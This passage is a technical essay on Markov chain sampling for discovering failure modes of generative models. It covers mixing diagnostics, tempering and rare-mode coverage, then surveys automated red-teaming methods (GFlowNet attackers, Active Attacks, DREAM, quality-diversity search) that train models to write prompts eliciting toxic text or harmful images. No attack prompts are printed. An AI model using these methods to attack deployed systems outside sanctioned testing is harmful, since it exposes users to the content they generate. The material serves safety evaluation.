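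A small bottleneck ratio also makes the gap small. If f is 1 inside S and 0 outside, the expression that defines the gap equals φ(S)/(1 − π(S)), which is at most 2φ(S). By Cheeger's inequality, the gap is at least half the square of the smallest bottleneck ratio over all sets with at most half the probability. A chain with detailed balance and a very small gap must therefore have a bottleneck.

Between two failure modes, the bottleneck is usually a region B of low target probability. Suppose the chain's steps are too short to jump over B. Every move out of the left mode L then goes into B. In the stationary distribution, the flow into B in one step can't exceed π(B), which gives

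φ(L) ≤ π(B)/π(L).

The tilt creates such barriers. A continuous generator connects any two failures through intermediate images, which may be harmless. If those images score 0 and the failures score 1, a pCN chain accepts a move out of a failure mode with probability e^(−λ), so the mode's bottleneck ratio is at most e^(−λ). In the street-scene example with λ = ln 10⁶, half of the target is on failures. The injury mode has a share of 0.45 and a bottleneck ratio of at most 10⁻⁶, so the mixing time is at least 250,000 steps. A stronger tilt would put more of the target on failures but make each failure mode harder to leave.

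In the extreme case of a hard target, the chain can't move between two parts of the failure set that lie further apart than its maximum step. Detailed balance still holds because the flow between them is zero in both directions, but the chain isn't irreducible and its spectral gap is zero. Gaussian noise allows steps of any size, but a pCN chain with β = 0.1 still has a probability of only about 10⁻²³ per step of crossing a gap one unit wide.

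### Two modes and a barrier

Suppose the target has two modes, L and R, each with probability about 0.5. Every crossing between them must enter a barrier region B, which has probability 10⁻⁶. A tester runs four chains for 10,000 steps each and draws each starting point from the target restricted to L, so the chains need no warm-up within that mode.

For any set A, the starting distribution gives A a probability of π(A ∩ L)/π(L), which is at most 2π(A). Now let the chain take one step. A distribution that is everywhere at most 2π becomes one that is everywhere at most 2πP, where P stands for one step of the chain, and πP = π because π is stationary. The inequality therefore survives every step:

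P(z_t is in A) ≤ 2π(A) for every t.

For the barrier B, this gives a chance of at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ at any one step. The chance that a chain is in B at some point during its 10,000 steps is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so it is at most 0.02. The chance that at least one of four chains reaches B is at most 0.08, so the probability that none does is at least 92%.

The derivation assumes only that the proposal can't jump over B, so using gradients, a better step size, or a single chain of 40,000 steps instead of four chains can't raise the chance above 8%. The true chance is probably lower, since a chain that enters the barrier tends to spend several steps there, and the sum counts each of them. The bottleneck ratio of L is at most 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the mixing time is at least 125,000 steps. If L contains injuries and R contains hateful symbols, the tester will most likely report that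 every failure is an injury, although half of the target consists of symbols.

### Why the diagnostics look healthy

A trace plot shows a quantity, such as the harm score, against the step number. The plot drifts if the chain is still moving towards its target distribution, and has long flat stretches if the chain gets stuck at one point. In the two-mode example, each chain starts in L and moves freely within it, so its plot is a level band of noise, as expected from a converged chain.

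The Gelman-Rubin statistic compares several chains. Let W be the average variance of the quantity within a chain, and V the variance of the chains' means. With n steps per chain, the statistic is

R̂ = √[((n − 1)/n × W + V) / W].

If the chains explore different regions, their means differ, V is large and R̂ is well above 1. Chains commonly pass the check if R̂ is below 1.1 or, under a stricter cutoff, below 1.01. Suppose that all four chains miss the same mode and stay in L, where 10,000 correlated steps are as informative as 500 independent draws. The chain means then have a variance of about W/500, and R̂ is about 1.001, which passes both cutoffs.

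This problem affects every test that uses only the recorded states. Suppose a second chain makes the same moves but stays put whenever the first would leave L. Its target is exactly π restricted to L, and it has fully converged because it starts in that distribution. The two chains' runs are identical from beginning to end with probability at least 92%, so a diagnostic that passes the second chain 95% of the time must pass the first at least 87% of the time.

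Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering*, make the general point that diagnostics based on a chain's history can't detect undiscovered modes without specialised knowledge of the distribution. They add that the Gelman-Rubin statistic is a poor guide when the modes' basins of attraction differ greatly in size. (A mode's basin is the set of starting points from which a chain ends up in it.)

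R̂ works better if the chains start in both modes. Suppose two chains stay in L and two in R, and the tester monitors a latent coordinate that has variance 1 in each mode and averages −2 in one and 2 in the other. The four chain means then have variance 5.3, and R̂ rises to about 2.5. But if the tester monitors only the harm score, and injuries and hateful symbols score about the same, R̂ stays close to 1 even with chains in both modes. Monitoring image features, such as the judge's category labels, is safer. Dorman and colleagues dropped samples that failed a similar comparison. Dropping chains that disagree with the others is risky, because the chain that disagrees may be the only one to have found another mode.

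### The difficulty of certifying convergence

A more powerful diagnostic might inspect the chain's program as well as its output. *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) shows that diagnosing convergence this way is computationally hard in general, even with considerable help.

They represent the chain as a circuit that takes the current state (a string of n bits) and some random bits, and outputs the next state. A generator, a judge and an acceptance rule running on a computer fit this description. In their first problem, the diagnostic receives the circuit, a starting state, a time t, and a correct upper limit t_max on the mixing time, and the chain is irreducible and aperiodic. The diagnostic may take any time that is polynomial in the size of its input, with t and t_max written in unary, so it can afford to run the chain for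 t_max steps. It has to distinguish between two cases:

- the chain comes within 1/4 − δ of its target before time t;
- the chain is still further than 1/4 + δ from its target at time ct.

Anything in between doesn't count, so the diagnostic has a margin of error in both distance and time. Bhatnagar and colleagues prove that the problem is hard for the class SZK (statistical zero knowledge) when 0 ≤ δ < 1/4, c ≥ 1 and

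c < (t_max/(4t)) × ln(2/(1 + 4δ)).

Complexity theorists believe that some problems in this class have no polynomial-time solution. If they are right, no general polynomial-time diagnostic exists. With δ = 1/8 and c = 1, the condition on c requires t_max to be at least about 14 times t. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a tester who already has a tight bound on the mixing time, but very few testers have one.

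In the second problem, the chain must be close to its target from every starting state. This problem is coNP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as checking that a logical formula has no solution. The condition here is c < ((3/4 − δ)/2) × √(t_max/(t²n³)), and the other assumptions are unchanged. The third problem has no limit on the mixing time, and t is written in binary, so a short input can describe a very large number of steps. It is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

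All three results concern the worst case over all circuits, so convergence might still be easy to prove for a particular generator and judge with the right structure. But the results do rule out a general-purpose convergence test, unless those widely held beliefs in complexity theory are wrong.

### Starting chains in different places

The simplest remedy is to start many chains at widely separated latent vectors. Each chain moves into a nearby mode, so together they may find several modes even if none crosses a barrier. The chance of finding a given mode depends on the size of its basin. If a random start falls into the basin with probability b, then m chains all miss it with probability (1 − b)^m. With four chains, this is 6% for b = 0.5 and 96% for b = 0.01. At b = 0.01, the tester needs about 300 chains for a 95% chance of finding the mode.

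Starting chains from dispersed points also leaves the modes' proportions wrong. If three chains stay in L and one stays in R, the pooled sample puts 75% of the probability in L because of where the tester started them. Longer runs won't change this unless a chain crosses between the modes.

Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, used this remedy to look for failures in three simulated control systems. They sampled simulator inputs, which were torques for a pendulum, pedestrian movements and sensor errors for a car, and instrument errors for a lunar lander. Their chains used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which gives the current point a random momentum, uses the slope of the log target to move it like a rolling ball, and proposes a point on the resulting path. They also replaced the hard failure set with a Gaussian function of the distance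 to failure, because a flat region gives the chain no slope to follow.

Delecki and colleagues expected a single chain to converge to one mode, so they ran 10, 20 or 30 chains of 1,000 samples each. For the lander, where they had found several isolated failure modes, they chose the starting points with a separate optimiser. The dispersion score in the table measures how much of the input space lies close to a sampled failure, not the number of failure modes.

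| System | Chains | Failures, HMC | Failures, independent sampling | Dispersion, HMC | Dispersion, independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a neural network controller | 10 | 98% | 0.3% | 0.75 | 0.024 |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 20 | 78% | 0.05% | 0.020 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Lunar lander | 30 | 16% | 0.003% | 0.21 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Each method drew the same number of samples, but an HMC sample takes far more computation. On the pendulum, HMC took 22 minutes and independent sampling took 2 minutes. HMC still produced about 30 times as many failures per minute, based on the failure rates and running times. For the lander, the independent samples contained about one failure, so their dispersion score provides very little information. A third method, a chain without gradients, had a dispersion score below 0.004 on every system.

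HMC also found kinds of failure that the other methods missed. With the car, the other methods found only collisions caused by sensor errors, while HMC also found collisions in which the pedestrian changed direction, including some where the pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped. With the pendulum, HMC found falls in both directions, and falls in one direction involved much more probable disturbances.

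The study doesn't report how often a chain moved from one mode to another. The variety may come entirely from the different starting points, in which case the share of each kind of failure in the sample would not match its share in the target. This doesn't matter for finding kinds of failure, and the results are good evidence that many gradient-guided chains do that well when there is a graded measure of distance to failure. None of these failures was very rare, though, since even the lander failed about once in 30,000 ordinary runs.

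### A start found by reinforcement learning

A chain on the hard target must start from a failure. In *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2025) use reinforcement learning to find one. An agent chooses the disturbances in a simulation and receives a reward for choosing probable disturbances, for getting closer to failure and for reaching it. A random-walk chain on the hard target then starts from the failure the agent finds.

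Lipkis and Agogino first tested their method on a drone whose altitude drifts at random, with an exactly known failure probability of 9.85 × 10⁻¹². After 100,000 learning episodes, they estimated the probability by running chains for 10 million trials, using a series of softer targets between the ordinary distribution and the hard one. The estimate was 13% too low, but its standard error corresponded to a factor of about 1.8 in either direction, so the close match was partly luck. Independent sampling would need about 10¹¹ trials to produce one failure. Over 1,000 repeated runs, the estimates of the log-probability were too high by 0.7 standard errors on average. Lipkis and Agogino say they can't yet explain this bias analytically.

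This is a large saving, but the drone fails only when its altitude drops too far, so there is one failure mode and no barrier to cross. The second test is more relevant. A simulated multirotor has to hover at the centre of a square, and an error in its control software switches off the corrections along both diagonals. That leaves four corridors, one towards each corner. The chain ran for 10 million trials and produced a large set of failures, while the same number of independent samples produced none. By symmetry, each corridor should receive a quarter of the chain's samples. Lipkis and Agogino don't give these shares, but they mention that asymmetries from the learned policy remained visible in the samples and faded gradually, as one would expect from a chain that starts with the wrong proportions and mixes slowly.

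### Parallel tempering

In parallel tempering, the tester runs several copies of the chain with different tilts, 0 = λ₀ < λ₁ < … < λ_N = λ. From time to time, two neighbouring copies propose to exchange their latent vectors, and the rule accepts the exchange with probability

min{1, exp[(λ_{k+1} − λ_k)(h_k − h_{k+1})]},

where h_k is the current harm score of copy k. It always accepts if the copy with the weaker tilt has the higher score. Exchanges preserve detailed balance for all the copies together, and the samples from the last copy follow the original target. A latent vector can move down to a weak tilt, where the barriers are low, wander off and come back up in another mode. With N + 1 copies, each round of steps needs N + 1 times as many calls to the generator and the judge.

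Woodard and colleagues' paper on rapid mixing gives four conditions that together guarantee this works in a reasonable time:

1. each copy moves quickly within any single mode;
2. the copy with the flattest target moves quickly between modes;
3. neighbouring targets overlap enough for exchanges to succeed;
4. every mode keeps a reasonable share of the probability in all the flattened targets.

"Reasonable" here means the quantities shrink at most polynomially as the problem grows. The bound behind these conditions is too loose for planning a run. With two modes, ten copies and every other factor at its best possible value, it guarantees only that the spectral gap is at least 3 × 10⁻⁹.

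Of the conditions, the fourth most often fails unnoticed. The standard form of tempering flattens the whole target by raising its density to a power s between 0 and 1, which favours wide modes over narrow ones. In their paper on slow mixing, Woodard and colleagues take two equally weighted normal distributions with standard deviations of 6 and 5. In 35 dimensions, their formula gives the narrower mode about half of the probability at s = 1, about 4% at s = 1/2, and 0.2% when s is close to 0. The effect grows exponentially with the dimension. In a 10,000-dimensional latent space, if one mode were only 1% narrower than another in every direction, its probability relative to the other's would shrink by a factor of about 10²² at s = 1/2.

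The flattened copies then almost never visit the narrow mode, and the unflattened copy can't cross the barrier to reach it. Woodard and colleagues prove that parallel tempering is exponentially slow on such targets, whatever temperatures the tester chooses (a higher temperature means a flatter target). Neighbouring copies may still exchange states often, and the flattest copy may mix well, so both of the checks testers usually run can look fine. If the tester flattens only the tilt, a mode can lose its share of the probability in a similar way when it has a low prior probability and gets its weight in the target from a high harm score.

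Bhatnagar and Randall studied the three-state Potts model from physics, in which each of n particles takes one of three colours and arrangements with more matching pairs are more probable. At a critical temperature, the model has one disordered mode and three ordered ones, in each of which a single colour dominates. They prove that tempering then takes time exponential in n, whatever set of temperatures it uses. Simulated tempering, in which a single chain moves up and down the temperatures, can even be exponentially slower than the ordinary chain at a fixed temperature, contrary to the usual assumption that it is slower by at most a modest factor. They also show that tempering takes only polynomial time on this model if a family of intermediate distributions designed for it replaces the flattened targets. To design such a family for a latent space, the tester would first have to know something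 about the modes.

Tempering doesn't remove the need for a graded score either. If the score is exactly 0 outside the failure set, the sampler accepts every move within a copy and every exchange between copies until one copy finds a failure. By the same argument as for a single chain, the probability that any of K copies started from prior draws finds a failure within n steps is at most K(n + 1)p.

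### Increasing the tilt gradually

Another remedy is to increase the tilt in stages for a whole population of chains, as neural bridge sampling does. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, use this approach both to find failures in robots and to repair them. They sample the parameters of a simulated environment, such as wind or the actions of other cars, from

p(φ) exp(−τ[J* − J(φ)]₊),

where p(φ) is the ordinary distribution of the parameters, J is the severity of the outcome, J* is the failure threshold, and the bracket is a smoothed version of the shortfall below it. In this formula τ is the strength of the tilt and rises from 0 to almost 1. After each increase, RADIUM adjusts the robot's control policy to handle the current failures, then looks for failures of the new policy. The chains use either random-walk steps or MALA.

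On a simulated driving task, the repair reduced the failure rate from 4.4% to 0.6% in 1,000 trials. On a physical one-tenth-scale car, the rate fell from 25% to 5%, but each policy had only 20 trials, so the counts were five failures and one. If the two policies were equally safe, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

Dawson and colleagues argue that sampling finds a more varied set of failures than optimisation. Their main evidence is indirect, because they measured failure rates and costs rather than how many failure modes the chains reached. Policies repaired with failures found by sampling generally failed less often than policies repaired with failures found by optimisation. Each population in their experiments had only five or ten members, so it could represent at most that many modes at a time. Once the tilt is strong, a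 population that has lost a mode has no chain running on a flatter version of the distribution to help find it again.

The paper also proves that MALA converges to these targets in a number of steps that grows only with the square of the dimension. The proof requires the log of the prior to be more strongly curved, outside some ball, than the severity function. A standard Gaussian prior has the same curvature everywhere, so if it satisfies this condition, the log of the target curves downwards everywhere and the target has only one mode. For a Gaussian latent space, the theorem therefore doesn't cover targets with several modes, where mixing is difficult.

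### Jumping between modes

A chain can also cross a barrier in a single jump. At most steps the tester uses a local proposal. At the rest, say one in a hundred, the chain draws a candidate from a fixed distribution r(z) that doesn't depend on the current state, and accepts it with probability

min{1, [π(z′) r(z)] / [π(z) r(z′)]}.

Each kind of step leaves π unchanged, and so does a random choice between them, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the chain's state. In the two-mode example, suppose one independent proposal in ten leads to an accepted jump to the other mode. The chain then changes modes about once in 1,000 steps, while crossing the barrier takes at least 500,000 steps on average.

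A suitable r is hard to find. If r is the latent prior, a jump finds a failure only as often as an independent draw from the prior does. A better r places a Gaussian around each known failure mode, but in many dimensions each Gaussian has to match its mode's shape very closely. For a single mode that is exactly a standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions, the chain accepts about 32% of its proposals if r is 1% too wide in every direction, but only a fraction of about 10⁻²¹ if r is 10% too wide. The tester also has to know where the modes are, so these jumps can correct the proportions between known modes but are unlikely to discover a new one.

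The tester can train a normalizing flow on samples from earlier chains until its outputs resemble the target, then use it as r. Because a flow is invertible, the tester can compute the exact density r(z) that the acceptance rule needs, and the rule corrects for the flow's errors. As with an adaptive step size, the tester should stop training before collecting the samples used for the results.

A flow trained on the four chains in the example would learn L almost perfectly and give R next to no probability. The chain would accept nearly all of the flow's proposals and appear to mix very well. Suppose one proposal in a million falls in R. The chain would almost certainly accept it, since the target is high there and r is low. But moves between the modes must balance in both directions, so leaving R through these jumps would take about a million independent proposals. If the acceptance rate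 of a learned proposal drops sharply late in a run, the chain may have just found a mode that was missing from the training data.

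## A well-mixed chain can still miss failure modes

Suppose a chain mixes so well that every recorded state is an independent draw from the target. It still visits each failure mode only in proportion to that mode's probability under the target. If a mode has probability 0.001, the chance that 1,000 draws all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. About 3,000 draws are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

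### Return times and hitting times

If an irreducible chain in its stationary distribution π is currently in a region A, the expected number of steps until it is next in A is 1/π(A), by Kac's formula. In the long run, the chain spends a share π(A) of its steps in A, so those steps are on average 1/π(A) apart. For a mode of weight 0.001, the mean return time is 1,000 steps, whether the chain mixes quickly or slowly.

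This average is easy to misread because a chain with small steps visits a mode in bursts. Suppose the chain leaves the mode on 1% of the steps it spends there. Then 99% of returns take a single step, so the other 1% must average about 99,900 steps to bring the overall average to 1,000. A tester whose chain starts outside the mode should expect to wait roughly 99,900 steps to reach it, rather than 1,000.

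The number of steps before a chain first reaches A is its hitting time. Take a chain that satisfies detailed balance, stays put at half of its steps and starts from its target. *Characterization of cutoff for reversible Markov chains* (2014) proves, in a slightly sharper form, that n successive states all miss A with probability at most

(1 − γπ(A))ⁿ,

where γ is the spectral gap. To see where the factor comes from, take any function f that is zero on A. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, E[f]² ≤ (1 − π(A)) E[f²], so Var f ≥ π(A) E[f²]. With z and z′ as consecutive states, the definition of the gap then gives

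E[f(z)f(z′)] ≤ E[f²] − γ Var f ≤ (1 − γπ(A)) E[f²].

If we discard every run that enters A, each step therefore shrinks what remains by at least the factor 1 − γπ(A).

The probability that such a chain misses A also has a lower limit, (1 − π(A))ⁿ, by the same argument used to show that a flat score can't beat independent sampling. Independent draws have a gap of 1, which makes the two limits equal. With π(A) = 0.001, a gap of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the chance of missing the mode is between 37% and 99%. The chain that visits in bursts is close to the upper limit. By detailed balance, it enters the mode as often as it leaves, on average once every 100,000 steps, so it has only about a 1% chance of a visit in 1,000 steps. With the same π(A) and gap, the upper limit falls to 5% after about 300,000 steps.

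If the chain doesn't start from its target, or doesn't satisfy detailed balance, a weaker result still holds. *Missing Mass Concentration for Markov Chains* (2020) notes that for any irreducible finite chain, the chance that it hasn't reached a region falls exponentially with the number of steps. The rate depends on the expected hitting time, which a tester usually doesn't know.

### A stronger tilt keeps the proportions

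In the street-scene generator with λ = ln 10⁶, the injury, real-person and hateful-symbol modes have target weights of 0.45, 0.045 and 0.005. About 600 independent draws from the target give a 95% chance of seeing the symbol, compared with 300 million from the latent prior. However, injuries remain 90 times as common as symbols.

The imbalance can be much worse. Suppose two modes both score 1, with prior probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸, and everything else scores 0.

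| Tilt strength λ | Weight of the common mode | Weight of the rare mode | Target draws for a 95% chance of seeing the rare mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |
| 5 | 0.015 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 million |
| 10 | 0.69 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 44,000 |
| 20 | 0.9999 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |

The ratio is 10,000 to 1 in every row. Beyond λ = 20, nearly all of the target's probability is already on failures, so a stronger tilt doesn't help. The hard target has the same limit.

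Unequal scores do change the ratio, and a strong tilt turns small differences in the judge's scores into large differences in weight. If one mode scores 0.9 and the other 1.0, a tilt of λ = 50 favours the second by a further factor of e⁵, or about 148. When the rare mode has the lower score, its disadvantage grows from 10,000 to about 1.5 million. When it has the higher score, the disadvantage shrinks to about 67. In that case, λ = 92 would balance the two modes, but at λ = 200 the rare mode would outweigh the common one by almost 50,000 to 1.

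### When the rarest mode is the worst

A judge's score is often the probability that an output is harmful, not the amount of harm it would do. Suppose a rare kind of failure has a prior probability of 10⁻⁸ and a common kind has 10⁻⁴, but each rare failure does 100,000 times as much harm as a common one. The rare kind then accounts for ten times as much expected harm. If both kinds get the same score, though, only about one in 10,000 of the chain's failure draws will be of the rare kind.

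If the tester can assign a severity score s(z), the target can be proportional to p(z)s(z). Each mode then receives draws in proportion to its contribution to expected harm, and the rare mode gets about 91% of them. It is hard to find a severity score that is roughly right across five orders of magnitude.

High coverage doesn't guarantee finding the worst failure either. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, simulated a search over 576 cells, each with a known severity between 0 and 1. Whenever the search reached a cell, they treated the cell as repaired and reduced its severity to almost zero. The worst remaining severity was 0.95 at both 55% and 82% coverage, and 0.62 at 96%. They also prove that the covered fraction alone can't give a useful upper bound on the worst remaining severity, because even a single missed cell may be the most severe.

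The severity of the worst failure can be bounded if there is a way to measure distance between failures. If severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, every possible failure lies within r of one that the tester has checked, and the checked failures have severity at most ε after repair, then the worst case has severity at most ε + Lr. Euclidean distance makes this approach impractical in a high-dimensional latent space. Putting a checked vector within 50 units of every point on the shell of a 10,000-dimensional Gaussian, whose radius is 100, would take more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ vectors. A useful guarantee would need a distance with far fewer effective dimensions and evidence that severity varies smoothly with that distance.

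### Proportional or equal weight

Whether these proportions are a defect depends on why the tester is sampling. When the generator is the product, a developer can use a proportional sample to decide what to fix first. A sample that weighted every failure mode equally would make a one-in-a-hundred-million symbol look as common as an injury. Where scores differ, weighting each sample by exp(−λh) removes the tilt.

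Sampling failures in proportion to how common they are is an inefficient way to discover every kind. If injuries, real people and symbols make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the failures, a tester needs 101 draws on average to see all three. If each kind were equally likely to be drawn, the average would be 5.5.

A tester who can label the modes can choose any weights. Let k(z) be the mode that contains z, and use the target

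π(z) ∝ p(z) exp(λh(G(z))) w_{k(z)}.

Setting w_k = 1/p_k gives equally scored modes equal weight. The prior probabilities p_k are unknown, but the tester can adjust the weights during warm-up until the chain visits the modes about equally often, then fix them and discard the warm-up. The same run can also estimate the original proportions if the tester divides each later sample's contribution by w_k. But the tester can't set a useful weight for a mode that nobody has found or listed.

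Equal weighting also depends on how someone draws up the list. Splitting injuries into ten kinds gives them ten of twelve shares instead of one of three, although neither the generator nor its users have changed. Proportional sampling doesn't have this problem, because splitting a mode also splits its probability. Instead of a list, the chain can use a distance measure to avoid outputs similar to earlier ones. That measure must already put different failure modes far apart, or the chain will collect superficial variations on one mode.

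### Attack generators that learn the proportions

Several red-teaming methods sample text prompts instead of latent vectors. Most train an attacker, a language model that writes prompts meant to make a target model misbehave. Standard reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for success, and the attacker often ends up repeating one successful prompt.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models*, used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, instead. It learns to produce each prompt x with probability proportional to a reward:

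R(x) = p_ref(x)ᵃ × exp(E[log c(x, y)]/β).

Here p_ref(x) is the prompt's probability under an ordinary language model, c(x, y) is a classifier's probability that the response y is toxic, and the average is over the target model's responses. With a = 1, this is a tilted target distribution in prompt space, with log c as the score and 1/β as the tilt strength. The proportions reflect how probable prompts are under the reference model, which needn't match how often users type them.

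The attacker learns by reducing the squared error

[log Z + log p_θ(x) − log R(x)]²,

where p_θ(x) is its probability of writing x, and Z is a constant that it also learns. If the error is zero for every possible prompt, the attacker draws independent samples from the target, with no chain to mix. But training only measures the error on prompts that the attacker has tried or stored, so the difficulty of reaching a new mode moves from the sampling run into the training.

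The strength of the tilt was hard to choose. With β = 0.1, halving the toxicity probability divides a prompt's weight by about 1,000, and Lee and colleagues tried values down to 0.01. They found that the attacker's prompts were either not diverse enough or not successful enough. They therefore added a second stage, which retrained the original language model on the collected prompts that passed thresholds for toxicity and plausibility, counting each prompt equally. The retrained model is no longer trained to sample prompts in proportion to their weights, but its training still favours some modes over others, because a mode with 1,000 collected variants counts 1,000 times as much as a mode with one.

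They trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it, a small safety-tuned model, then tried 1,024 prompts from each attacker on that model and ten others. The success rates are averages over five runs.

| Attacker | Success on Gemma-2b-it | Success on the other ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation (REINFORCE) | 98% | 0% on nine, 91% on one |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 0% | 0% |
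| GFlowNet, first stage only | 12% | 4–44% |
| GFlowNet with retraining | 85% | 23–77% |

REINFORCE had the highest success rate on Gemma-2b-it, but its prompts were almost identical, so that rate doesn't measure how well it covered the failure modes. The stage that samples in proportion to the reward did poorly on its own. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety-tuned models give toxic responses too rarely to guide the training, much as a nearly flat harm score doesn't guide a chain toward failures. Retraining took less than 5% of the total training time.

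Other GFlowNet work also suggests that the objective is hard to reach in practice. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that noisy rewards speed up mode collapse, in which an attacker settles on a few kinds of prompt. Its training method compares prompts in pairs, so Z cancels as it does in the Metropolis-Hastings ratio, and the ideal attacker still samples in proportion to the reward. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) reports high success rates in Turkish and English, but also high similarity among the attacks. It argues that the attacks' high toxicity makes up for this, which may be true for a tester who wants many examples but not for one who wants coverage.

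### Diversity measures and changing targets

Lee and colleagues measured diversity as the average cosine distance between prompt embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, found that an attacker could do well on this measure while its prompts were concentrated in a few hazard categories. They propose a categorical distance: give each prompt a vector with a 1 for its category and 0 elsewhere, and average the cosine distances between these vectors. This amounts to the chance that two random prompts belong to different categories, or

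1 − Σₖ qₖ²,

where qₖ is the share of prompts in category k.

That is a better measure of balance, but it barely changes when a rare mode is missing. For three modes with shares of 90%, 9% and 1%, it equals 0.18. If the 1% mode disappears and the other two keep their ratio, it falls only to 0.17, while coverage falls from 100% to 67%.

*Active Attacks* tries to push the attacker, a GFlowNet, out of modes it has already found. Yun and colleagues periodically train the target model to refuse the prompts collected so far, which lowers the reward in those regions, and then restart the attacker from its original state. After several rounds, they retrain it on the prompts from all rounds. Within a round, the attacker still aims to sample in proportion to a reward, but the reward changes between rounds, so the final collection of prompts doesn't follow any single target distribution. The prompts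 from later rounds also worked against a modified model, so the tester has to try them on the original before counting them as its failures.

Yun and colleagues compared *Active Attacks* with an ordinary GFlowNet by training a copy of the target model on each method's prompts, then attacking each copy with the other method's prompts. The GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on prompts from *Active Attacks*, whose own attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the other copy. Both methods had the same number of reward queries, and the extra training added about 6% to the running time. This is good evidence that the ordinary GFlowNet had missed vulnerabilities. Diversity stopped increasing after about five rounds, which Yun and colleagues take as a sign that five are enough to cover the modes. It could also mean that the attacker can't find the remaining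 ones.

### DREAM's diversity term

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, address the conflict between proportional sampling and discovery directly. They train a language model to write prompts that make image generators produce harmful pictures. They begin with the target

q(x) ∝ exp(−βE(x)),

where the energy E(x) is low if the picture closely matches a written description of the harm. Unlike the GFlowNet reward, this formula has no factor for how plausible the prompt is. Two equally effective prompts have the same weight even if one is far more likely in normal use. A mode's weight therefore depends on how many effective prompts it contains.

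Li and colleagues found that aiming at this target alone gave prompts with little variety in meaning. They suggest that certain keywords and their close variants may dominate the target, leaving other kinds of prompt unvisited in a limited sample. They add a penalty, with strength η, for the average similarity between the embeddings of two generated prompts. Minimising the full objective leads to a distribution that satisfies

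p(x) ∝ exp(−β[E(x) + 2η S(x)]),

where S(x) is the average similarity between x and the prompts that p itself produces. A prompt loses weight if many others resemble it, so the method gives up the original proportions on purpose. When it generates prompts, it also raises the randomness of the next word if the most likely choice has already appeared often, which changes the proportions further.

Each test used 1,024 sampled prompts and counted a prompt as successful if at least one of three images contained the specified harm. For sexual content on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DREAM succeeded with 92.2% of its prompts, at an average similarity of 0.50. FLIRT, an earlier method that uses a language model to rewrite prompts, had almost the same success rate, 91.8%, but a similarity of 0.77. On five versions of the generator with extra safety training, DREAM's success rates were between 72% and 91%,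 and its similarity scores were between 0.49 and 0.57, close to the 0.47 to 0.54 of two human-written collections.

These scores measure variety within one kind of harm, because the tester describes the harm before each run. If the tester does a separate run for each description on a list, every listed kind gets equal effort, regardless of how rare it is. Within each kind, the embedding distance determines what counts as different.

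### One place for every kind of failure

Quality-diversity search doesn't try to sample outputs in proportion to a target distribution. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides possible outputs into a grid of cells and keeps the highest-scoring example found in each. It repeatedly alters a stored example and scores the result, which replaces the current example in its cell if it scores higher. Each cell holds only one example, so a common kind of failure can't crowd out a rare one in another cell.

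*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid of 14 risk categories by a list of attack styles. It trains several specialised attackers, rewards each for producing the requested combination, and stores prompts by cell to keep the training data varied. Wang and colleagues report 27.63% more coverage than earlier methods, including GFlowNets, and a 25.97% higher quality-diversity score, which combines the number of filled cells with the quality of their contents. The tested models included GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat. Part of the advantage probably comes from the metric, because coverage counts the same categories and styles that the method rewards. Wang and colleagues would answer that these categories describe real security threats better than embedding distance does. That seems fair as long as the list is good.

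A filled cell may still contain no failure. Shihab and Afrin distinguish cells that the search has visited from cells where it has found a verified failure. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) likewise tracks coverage separately from the number of cells above a severity threshold. Coverage and success can differ widely even in harmless tasks. *Diverse Prompts* (2025) used MAP-Elites to look for prompts that improve a model's performance. Good prompts covered more than 60% of the grid in 21 of 28 runs, compared with 6 for random search. On one logic task, though, the search reached most of the grid but found good prompts in only about 20% of it.

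Shihab and Afrin also tested real process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. They looked for edits that made a correct solution wrong but raised its score, using a grid of five kinds of edit by five sizes. They found 44 such failures in one model when they averaged its step scores, mostly from plausible padding, but only one when they used the lowest step score. Retraining on the failures made the model more robust, though Shihab and Afrin attribute this to the retraining rather than to the diversity of the examples. Finding more kinds of failure is still useful for an audit, even if it doesn't improve the retraining.

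Some methods avoid a fixed grid. Novelty search rewards behaviour that differs from what it has already found, and *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts into species by the compatibility of their texts. Both still need a way to measure difference, and prompts with very different wording can exploit the same weakness.

| Method | What determines how often a kind of failure appears | Keeps target proportions? |
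|---|---|---|
| Tilted Metropolis-Hastings chain | Latent prior and harm score | Yes, after mixing |
| GFlowNet, first stage | Plausibility and toxicity | Yes, if training succeeds |
| GFlowNet with retraining | Number of collected prompts | No |
| *Active Attacks* | Prompts collected against a changing model | No |
| DREAM | Harm, reduced by similarity to other prompts | No |
| MAP-Elites | One place per cell | No |

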